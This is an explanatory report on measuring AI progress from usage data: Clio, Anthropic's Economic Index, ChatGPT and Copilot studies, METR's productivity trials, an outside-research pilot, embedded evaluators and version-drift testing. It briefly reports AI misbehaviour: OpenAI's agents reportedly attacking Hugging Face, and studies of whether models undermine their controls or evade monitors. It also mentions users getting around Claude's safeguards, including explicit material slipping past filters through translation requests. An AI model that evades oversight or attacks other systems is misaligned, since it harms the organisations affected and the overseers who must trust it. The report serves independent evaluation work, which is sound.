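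Claude next answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary software can answer some of them, such as how many messages the user sent. Others, such as "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?", require reading the conversation. For these open-ended questions, the instructions limit Claude to two sentences and forbid proper nouns, including the names of people and places. If a woman in Leeds asked about a dishwasher that her landlord, Mr Hughes, refused to replace, Claude might answer that the user wanted help fixing a broken dishwasher.

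When a question has multiple-choice or numerical answers, the software counts them. It groups open-ended answers by meaning. A small language model first converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called *k*-means then sorts the answers into *k* groups. It places *k* centres among them, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers and repeats until the groups stop changing. There can be thousands of groups. Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because knowing it would help spammers work out how much they could do before their activity formed its own group.

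To name a group, Claude reads 50 answers from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description. An answer about a dishwasher might be in a group titled "Troubleshoot household appliances". Claude also arranges the groups under broader headings.

The tool keeps a group only if it contains enough conversations from enough separate accounts, so one person with an unusual problem cannot form a group alone. Tamkin and colleagues do not give the minimums. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of attacks on the tool's privacy, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep. Finally, Claude checks the descriptions of the remaining groups and removes any that contain private information.

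The analysts are left with titles and counts, which they can publish as percentages. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that introduced the tool, reported that web and mobile app development made up over 10% of conversations, education more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost only about $49 in model fees. But the minimum group sizes that protect users also remove rare events, and a safety assessor may care most about a failure that happened only five times.

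### What the accuracy figures cover

To test the tool, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, on topics chosen in advance. The tool assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language but 84% on a separate set of conversations about harmful topics. Because the researchers supplied the 20 categories, the result shows that the tool can sort conversations into known categories, but it is weaker evidence that the categories the tool invents are sensible.

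Reviewers also checked the tool's work on real conversations. They judged 93% of Claude's summaries of ordinary conversations accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where Claude left out some of the requests. About 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their group. In a privacy check of 5,000 conversations, a model found information that could identify a person or a small organisation in about 10% of them. The share fell to 1.5% in the summaries and to zero in the final group descriptions.

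All of the accuracy figures are for grouping by topic. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), written after a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic warns against citing them for questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, which the original paper did not validate. This matters for measuring AI progress because the text of a conversation can show that it was about a dishwasher, but whether the advice worked depends on what happened afterwards.

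Usage data can reveal failures when there is something to compare it with. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often Anthropic's safety filters had flagged the group. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements revealed that the filters often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation, and wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs. The filters also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, which a team writing a fixed test would probably not have thought to include.

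### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic's main regular publication of usage data is the Economic Index. The first edition, in February 2025, used about a million conversations from seven days and kept only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). The Index matches conversations to O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and their tasks. In November 2025, for example, the task of modifying software to correct errors accounted for 6% of conversations in Anthropic's consumer app and 10% of records from the API.

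Those figures come from the January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, in which Anthropic (2026) also began to measure success. Claude reads each conversation and judges whether it achieved what the user wanted. *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of that edition, gives a success rate of 66% for tasks that require a college-level education. The success rate was lower for tasks that would take a person longer, much as it is in METR's time-horizon tests.

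The resemblance is interesting, but Claude's users, unlike METR, choose tasks they expect Claude to manage, and they can correct it when it goes wrong. Both would make long tasks look easier than they are for a model without help. Claude also grades its own work.

In the newest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) replaced the seven-day snapshots with a small continuous sample. This showed how much a snapshot's timing can affect its results. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

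The June edition also found that 93% of conversations in the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, produced some output. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) misreported this as 93% of conversations "producing useful outcomes", when the figure includes wrong explanations as well as right ones.

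Another result separates the effect of the model from that of the harness better than most published evidence. Anthropic had Claude rate, from 1 to 5, how much freedom users gave it to make decisions. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. Claude Code users choose the most powerful models far more often, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, which was still 0.26 points among conversations that all used Sonnet models. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single request. If Claude Code becomes more popular, people will therefore appear in usage data to trust AI with more decisions, even if the models stay the same.

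Anthropic surveyed users to gather evidence from outside their conversations, and linked about 9,700 responses to the respondents' usage. In the survey, 86% reported gains in speed and 69% reported gains in quality. The respondents were fairly frequent Claude users who agreed to take part, so their opinions probably overstate the benefits to a typical worker.

Anthropic has since published a narrower study of scientific research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that it covered 207,049 sessions and that data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code. Yet the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A task can account for much of the usage because people do it often or because AI is good at it, even if other tasks matter more to them.

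### OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenRouter

The best-known study of ChatGPT use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. They used AI models to classify messages from about 1.1 million consumer conversations. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming about 4%. On Claude, computing and mathematical tasks accounted for about a third of conversations in late 2025. This difference probably reflects who uses each product more than what the models can do, and it means no single provider's traffic represents AI use in general.

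Chatterji and colleagues also looked for signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. In late 2024, good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones, and by July 2025 they were more than four times as common. Of all the results in these studies, this comes closest to showing improvement over time, but ChatGPT's users and their requests changed over the same months. The method also misses users who close the window in annoyance instead of replying.

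In 2024, Microsoft published an early study of 80,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, its search chatbot. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft analysed 200,000 more and separated what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. If a user asks how to make a printer work, the user is trying to operate office equipment, but the AI is teaching. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap. An analyst who counted only users' goals might conclude that the AI was doing work that it was only coaching people to do. A later Microsoft study, *It's About Time* (2025), covered 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025 and found that health was the most common topic on phones.

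OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many providers, so it can see when customers switch between companies' models. Its *State of AI* (2025), written with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, drew on more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the study. The share of requests about programming may have grown much less, because a coding agent may reread thousands of lines of code for a single request.

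| Study | Sample | Period | Evidence that the request succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, January 2026 | 1 million app conversations and 1 million API records | November 2025 | Claude's judgment |
| Economic Index, March 2026 | 1 million from each | 5–12 February 2026 | Claude's judgment |
| Economic Index, June 2026 | Continuous sample, plus a survey | Spring 2026 | Survey answers |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | About 1.1 million conversations | May 2024 to June 2025 | A model's reading of the user's next message |
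| *Working with AI* | 200,000 conversations | January to September 2024 | Users' thumbs up or down, and a model's judgment |
| *State of AI* | Over 100 trillion tokens | Mostly the year to November 2025 | Only whether customers kept using a model |

None of these studies gave the same requests to an old model and a new one, so none of them measures a version change.

### From time saved to national productivity

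Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, used 100,000 conversations from Claude's consumer app to study how much time people save by using Claude. For each conversation, they had Claude estimate how long a competent professional would need to do the work without AI and how long the user had spent doing it with Claude. If the estimates are 90 minutes and 18 minutes, the saving is 1 − 18/90, or 80%, which is roughly the average the study found.

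The time savings varied a lot between tasks. Claude estimated that teachers took 11 minutes to develop course materials that would otherwise have taken four and a half hours. The estimated saving was only 20% for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly.

Tamkin and McCrory then extrapolated to the whole US economy. For each occupation, Claude estimated how workers divide their time among tasks. It put writing and maintaining code, for instance, at 23% of a programmer's time. The total gain in labour productivity is then

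*G* = Σ (occupation's share of all US wages) × (task's share of working time) × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI),

where the sum runs over every task in every occupation. Tasks that did not appear in the sample count as zero. For an 80% saving, the logarithm is ln 5, or about 1.61.

Spread over ten years, the total came to 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would double the US rate since 2019. As a rough check, saving 80% of the time on about 11% of all paid work would give the same total gain of 0.18 (0.11 × 1.61 ≈ 0.18). Tamkin and McCrory present this as an exercise, not a forecast. It assumes that everybody adopts AI within the decade and that models never improve on those of 2025, though they already have.

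The time estimates are a more serious problem. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, where 1 would mean it had ordered every task correctly. This is respectable, since the developers' own estimates reached only 0.50 with much more background knowledge, but Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. Rewording the question changed Claude's answers little, which shows that they are consistent but not that they are accurate.

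The software test covered only the time a person would need without AI. Tamkin and McCrory had no comparable check on the time users spent with Claude, much of which may fall after the conversation ends. Suppose the teacher who finished in 11 minutes then spent an hour correcting the material. The saving would still be 74%, down from 96%, but the logarithm in the formula would fall from 3.2 to 1.3, so this task would add less than half as much to the national total. Small errors in the time spent with AI can therefore greatly change the final figure. Randomised trials, which compare people working with and without AI, have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases AI slowed people down. Some of those trials used older models, so they don't show how large the error is.

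The original calculation also treated every conversation as a success. In January 2026, Anthropic accounted for its new success rates, which reduced the gain from 1.8 percentage points a year to roughly 1 to 1.2. A reduction of this size makes sense if tasks save time only when Claude succeeds, because it succeeds about two-thirds of the time and two-thirds of 1.8 is 1.2. Even the lower estimate may be too high, because failed attempts can also waste time.

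### When the users change and the model does not

The March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, *Learning curves*, shows how misleading trends in usage data can be. It compared conversations from February 2026 with those from November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Between the two samples, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a substantially better model, and Opus 4.6 came out during the February sample. Yet people seemed to be using Claude for simpler things. The average wage for the kind of work in the conversations fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90, and the education needed to write the users' prompts fell from 12.2 years to 11.9.

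Anthropic attributes this to a change in its users. Many new users signed up wanting sports results and product comparisons, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Programmers were also moving from the chat app to Claude Code, which Anthropic counted as API traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and the Index can label each as a different task. Programming could therefore become a smaller share of the chat data and look more varied in the API data even if programmers were doing the same work as before.

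A change in who uses a model can also affect success rates. Anthropic found that conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had joined at least six months earlier. The gap was about three points among people doing the same narrow task, and four after Anthropic also controlled for factors such as country and choice of model. Experience may make people better at using Claude. People who got poor results may also have left, so that the long-standing users who remained were the satisfied ones.

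Here is how a gap like that can hide an improvement. The numbers are invented, apart from the five-point difference between the groups.

| | Share of conversations before | Success before | Share of conversations after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 60% | 75% | 30% | 76% |
| New users | 40% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Everyone | 100% | 73% | 100% | 72.5% |

The new model is one point better for both groups, but the overall success rate falls by half a point because newcomers now make up most of the traffic. An analyst who knows the figures for each group can separate the two effects. If *w* is a group's share of conversations and *s* its success rate, and *w*′ and *s*′ are the later values, then

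change in overall success = Σ *w*′(*s*′ − *s*) + Σ (*w*′ − *w*)*s*.

The first sum is the improvement within groups, here +1 point, and the second is the effect of the changing mix, here −1.5 points. An outsider who sees only the overall rate cannot make this calculation.

Even with figures for each group of users, success rates might not show how much a model has improved. Experienced users may give a better model harder work, so their success rate could stay flat even if the model improved a great deal. Changes to the product can also affect usage. The share of conversations in which users simply handed Claude a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, which seemed to reflect growing trust in better models. It then fell to 32% in November, and Anthropic suggested that new features such as memory and file creation might have encouraged people to work more collaboratively.

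The model that judges the conversations may also change. Claude judges whether conversations succeeded and estimates how long tasks would take, and Tamkin and McCrory found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time estimates correlated more closely with real times than those of its predecessor, Sonnet 4. If Anthropic uses a newer model to analyse each edition, part of any trend could come from the change of model. Anthropic could check this by having one model assess both old and new conversations.

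### How much business use the studies cover

Businesses are especially important for measuring AI progress because they often repeat the same task thousands of times and know whether it worked. The usage studies cover businesses less well than consumers. The original Clio study and *How People Use ChatGPT* covered only consumer plans, and the Copilot studies covered Microsoft's consumer products.

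The Economic Index has included API traffic since September 2025, and its API results differ considerably from those for the consumer app. In November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up 46% of API records, compared with 34% of app conversations. Office and administrative work had grown by three percentage points in three months, to 13%. By February 2026, the shares of sales outreach and automated trading had at least doubled. API customers also tended to give Claude a task and let it work on its own, so API traffic may be a better guide than chat to which jobs companies are automating.

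The Index counts only API requests sent directly to Anthropic, which leaves out companies that use Claude through another firm's cloud service. It also cannot show what happens in the customer's business after a request, so Claude could count a false promise of a refund, like those at Larkfield, as a success.

OpenAI published figures on its business customers in *The State of Enterprise AI* (2025). Weekly messages from companies on its Enterprise plan had grown about eightfold in a year, and workers said they saved 40 to 60 minutes a day. The growth in messages is good evidence of demand, but it could just as easily come from more employees having accounts as from better models. OpenRouter's data is all API traffic, but it comes from developers who chose to buy through an intermediary, and they may be more willing than most companies to switch models to save money.

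Outsiders can't check most of what providers publish about usage. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public collection of real AI conversations meant to provide one. Anthropic releases the combined data behind its Index, so other researchers can reanalyse the totals, but it chooses the questions that Claude answers about each conversation. In its 2026 pilot, it let three outside groups write their own questions.

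## Letting outside researchers put questions to private data

Outside researchers have recently gained two ways to study AI companies' private data. In a pilot that Anthropic ran in spring 2026, three teams wrote questions about how people use Claude and received combined answers without seeing any conversations. Since October, a few evaluators have also begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they see much more, but the companies can remove evidence from the evaluators' reports. Neither arrangement covers the businesses that build products on these models, though such a business could adopt terms from both.

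### How the pilot worked

The teams came from Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR. Anthropic already knew all three and chose them partly because it trusted them to cope with an unfinished programme. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), their studies were probably the first public ones that outsiders had run independently on an AI company's usage data.

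Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation in its sample, with help from Anthropic's staff on the wording. The team then tried its questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where it could compare Claude's answers with the original text. After a last round of changes, Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the questions, and the company ran them on its own data. Stanford and Oxford each received results for about 250,000 conversations from the chat app, and METR for about 250,000 from Claude Code, all from April and May. The teams received only the descriptions and sizes of groups of conversations, and had about 60 days to analyse them.

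The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, the company's own secrets, and accuracy. Otherwise the teams could publish whatever they found, even if it embarrassed Anthropic. The company asked for some corrections to how the teams described its tool.

Before handing over the results, Anthropic's staff read every group description and removed or edited a few.

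| Team | Groups removed or edited | Conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it withheld descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards, kept descriptions of what those users were trying to do, and gave the teams a reason for each cut. The Oxford figures leave out one question, which Anthropic dropped because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. These losses are small for a study of ordinary use but would matter more to someone studying how safeguards fail. Anthropic has published the data as the teams received it, so other researchers can check the teams' conclusions but not the cuts.

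### What Stanford and Oxford found

The SALT Lab found that people handed Claude consequential tasks (those that affect other people or are hard to undo) in more than half of conversations, according to Anthropic (2026). Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves and give AI low-stakes work. People were most likely to hand over consequential tasks when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction while Claude assisted, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote before using it.

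The SALT Lab also found that friction was common and often productive, because people who worked out why Claude had misunderstood them gave clearer instructions and got better results. This makes friction hard to use as a measure of quality. A user may correct Claude four times because the model is bad or because the user has high standards, and a method that infers satisfaction from the user's next message could easily confuse the two.

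The Oxford lab is studying how people feel while they use Claude, and its results are preliminary. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, to engage more intellectually when it was eccentric, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment closely resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing. These results don't show that Claude's behaviour caused the feelings, because cheerful users may also prompt warmer replies.

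Both teams relied on Claude to make judgments, such as how consequential a task was or how a user felt, that the tool's published accuracy figures do not cover. A slightly different definition of a consequential task could also change the "more than half" figure.

### Why METR's controlled trial stopped working

METR usually used randomised trials to measure how much time coding agents save and whether newer models save more. Developers listed tasks they planned to do, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

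METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

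The larger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks in case METR made them do the work without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI helped most, and probably underestimated the gain from AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

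METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more willing to decline to take part. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but they consider their data very weak evidence of how much.

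METR (2026) is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from holding any back but would make the work less like their own. Or it could randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce selection among tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR also plans to make more use of surveys and of records from ordinary work.

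### Estimating time savings from transcripts

METR had already tried working from such records. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026, using a ratio adapted from Anthropic's study of time savings:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

METR used OpenAI's GPT-4o to shorten each transcript by summarising what the agent did, while keeping the code changes in full. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful parts without AI. METR told it to exclude failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents.

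To estimate the time with AI, METR counted the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents. Suppose a programmer types messages at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:34. These fall in two windows, which makes 20 minutes. If GPT-5 estimates that the finished work would have taken two hours by hand, the factor is 6. This method misses time the programmer spends reading code without typing, which would make the factor too high.

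The staff's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these as soft upper bounds and thinks the real productivity gains were substantially lower. GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the 34 estimates people made for comparison, and most were too long. Staff also used Claude for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. An agent that builds a small, convenient tool in ten minutes may appear to save five hours, but the real benefit is smaller if nobody would have spent five hours building it.

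The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who works four times as fast during four hours of coding, and at normal speed during four hours of meetings, does 20 hours' work in eight, which is 2.5 times as fast overall.

The transcripts contain only tasks that people chose to give to AI. This selection works in the opposite direction to the trial's, which lost tasks that people refused to do without AI. The true value probably lies between the two results, but METR cannot use them as exact limits because they come from different people doing different work.

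The staff member with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while everyone else averaged between about 1 and 1.5. The trial had developers work on one task at a time, so it may have missed some of the benefit of running agents in parallel. METR could not tell whether the extra agents made people more productive or mostly produced extra low-value work.

### Comparing Claude models across a release

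The Anthropic pilot let METR try this approach on far more people. Anthropic chose a sampling period for METR that included the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare time savings before and after the release. Preliminary results suggest that newer models bring a significant speed-up over older ones. Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take also correlated with real completion times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the size of the speed-up or the strength of the correlation.

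METR was still finishing its write-up when Anthropic announced these results on 26 August, and had not listed it among its updates by 5 November. For now, the public knows the direction of the pilot's most relevant result but not its size.

The comparison is still better designed than most usage studies. All the conversations came from one product within a few weeks, which leaves less time for a wave of new customers or a school holiday to change the mix of users. But users choose which model to run, and people who switch on the first day may be more skilled or more ambitious. Someone might give the old model a one-hour job, which it finishes in 20 minutes, and give the new model an eight-hour job, which it finishes in an hour. The time savings factor would rise from 3 to 8, even if the old model would have done just as well on the longer job.

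METR could reduce this problem by comparing the same developers before and after they switched. However, it received only combined results, and Anthropic's tool does not yet support research that follows users over time. METR also hopes to use the study to learn how much AI speeds up research itself. So far, METR (2026) has estimated this speedup for Anthropic's staff with a simple economic model.

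### How the wording of a question can mislead

Anthropic learned during the pilot that a question could work well on WildChat but fail on Claude's own traffic. WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations, so categories that suit it may not fit conversations about drafting contracts. The mismatch was probably worse for METR, because WildChat consists of chats and METR was studying coding sessions.

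Anthropic's own analysts deal with such problems by revising a question many times over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They also couldn't read the conversations in a suspicious group to see what had gone wrong.

In its guidance to the teams, Anthropic warns that if a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. An analyst who counted the answers could conclude that AI fails constantly, even if most of the conversations were fine. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option, or first using a separate classifier to pick out the conversations that contain a problem.

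The tool also tends to describe problems too harshly. Claude names the groups under instructions to prefer descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear. This helps Anthropic find misuse, but it can also lead Claude to label ordinary legal help as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A group's name may also reflect its worst conversations more than its typical ones.

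Group sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and the tool puts each conversation in only one group, although roughly 10% of conversations cover several topics. Anthropic advises researchers to measure how common something is by giving Claude fixed categories, and to use the open-ended groups only to understand what each category contains.

Software can check the answers to some questions without anyone reading the conversation. In its own study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify each session and compared the results with automatic records of whether any lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as writing or modifying code contained code changes. There is no such record of whether a user felt frustrated or whether legal advice was sound.

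The pilot also left out every customer on a Team, Enterprise or API plan, so companies like Larkfield were missing. METR's sample was narrower still, because it included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data. Anthropic's Economic Index covers API traffic, so the tool can process it, but nobody outside Anthropic has yet been able to choose the questions.

### The privacy attack

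Before publishing the pilot data, Anthropic gave it to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London and asked the lab to break the data's privacy protections. The researchers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. They were told that a breach meant linking a real person to a conversation, learning something sensitive about a person or small group, or connecting an identifiable organisation to something it had not made public.

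They failed to identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description contained details specific to that software. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people used the project. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

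The result is reassuring about the data Anthropic released. It is less informative about business data, where a distinctive phrase might identify a single company. The Imperial researchers also worked only from finished results, so they did not test whether someone could expose another user by planting conversations during the sampling period. Anthropic considers that attack impractical, partly because it reveals the sampling period only after a study has ended.

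Readers can sometimes work out numbers that the tool suppresses. If a group contains 100 conversations, and the published figures are 70% for low frustration and 29% for medium, the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic accepts this unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

Anthropic says that all these reviews made the pilot slow and expensive, and it has not decided how far to expand it.

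### Working inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can look directly at much of what the pilot teams could only ask about. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

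OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar "employee-like access" in September. The agreements the company announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

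| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Six weeks from early December | Six staff for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
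| Publication | Its own risk assessments | A report on released models only | Two reports |
| Company's control | Can redact any non-public information | Can request redactions of non-public information | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | What it could not assess, and how redactions affected its conclusions |

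Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that evaluators could speak freely only to approved employees and could not read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees often tell investigators about problems that nobody thought to put in official documents. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

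OpenAI's other two partners are METR and Goodfire. METR intends to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed, and will choose what to investigate within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but considers it well short of what Altman promised.

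METR's work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can publicly disagree with its host. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's separate October assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

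That table is needed because deeper access has brought heavier redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, and METR could publish or at least describe almost everything important to its conclusions. By October, METR was seeing far more of Anthropic's research but had to leave most of its best evidence out of the public report. Showing evaluators only what a company is willing to publish would avoid these redactions, but the evaluators would learn less.

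In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that trusted evaluators can replace public evidence. Cotra argues that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could simply confirm or reject, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to use their own judgment, which others cannot examine or improve if the evidence stays private. This objection is weaker for a simple comparison of two models on the same tasks, because an evaluator can publish the method and the result without publishing the tasks.

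### Could a deployer offer the same?

A deployer could let a researcher write questions and return only combined answers, as Anthropic did. The answers might be more reliable, because deployers know more about what happened after a conversation. A researcher could ask how often Larkfield's new model promised a refund after the payment system returned an error, and Larkfield could check the model's answers against its payment records. Larkfield could also let the researcher read a few dozen transcripts in its office to quickly spot any badly worded questions.

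Small numbers would be a problem. Suppose the new model handled 4,000 conversations during Larkfield's two-week test. At the rates in the example, it closed 2,400 of them without human help, and 240 of those reopened. Those 240 are enough to study as one group, but if Larkfield serves 40 shops, each shop has only six on average. Any sensible minimum group size for privacy would hide differences between shops. Some shops might also be recognisable from a description of what they sell, much as the Imperial researchers recognised the open-source project.

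The burden would be harder for a deployer to bear, since even Anthropic, with its own research, legal and privacy staff, found the pilot a strain. A short visit by one or two researchers with a fixed list of questions would be more realistic. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI offers a model. OpenAI provides the equipment and computing power but does not pay Transluce.

The deployer would have to trust the researchers with its secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename. Even so, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but a small company might still hesitate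 to hand over customer records.

A researcher measuring AI progress, however, may not need customer records. Larkfield could run its 300 offline tasks on the old and new models under the researcher's supervision, then publish pass rates for each kind of task and any changes to the harness, while keeping the tasks secret. The pilot's contract would be the most useful part to copy. It was signed before anyone knew the results, and it limited Anthropic's objections to named grounds. If Larkfield also let the researcher disclose what it had withheld, as Apollo and METR can, it could not suppress a disappointing result in secret.

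Larkfield, which answers messages about late parcels, would have less reason to agree to this than the model providers did, because nobody is putting comparable pressure on it. OpenAI made its promise after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

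## Detecting changes in quality from one model version to the next

The quality of an AI product can change because the provider releases a new model, changes what it serves under an existing model's name, or has a fault in the systems that run the model. A deployer may see the same signs in all three cases, such as a lower success rate or more complaints. Each kind of change needs its own test, and most companies have too few test tasks to detect anything but a large drop in quality. In the best-documented cases, users noticed the problem before the provider's own tests detected it.

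### Three kinds of change and how to test for them

A named new version is the easiest change to test, because the deployer knows when it arrives and can usually still run the old one. To compare the two, the deployer runs the same tasks on both, with the same harness and grading. Scores from different editions of CursorBench would not work for this comparison, because Cursor changes the tasks between editions.

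Some model names in a provider's API point to whichever version the provider currently prefers, so the model behind the name can change without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through one such name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Because the deployer doesn't know when an unannounced change happens, it has to run a set of tasks every day and watch for a shift in the results.

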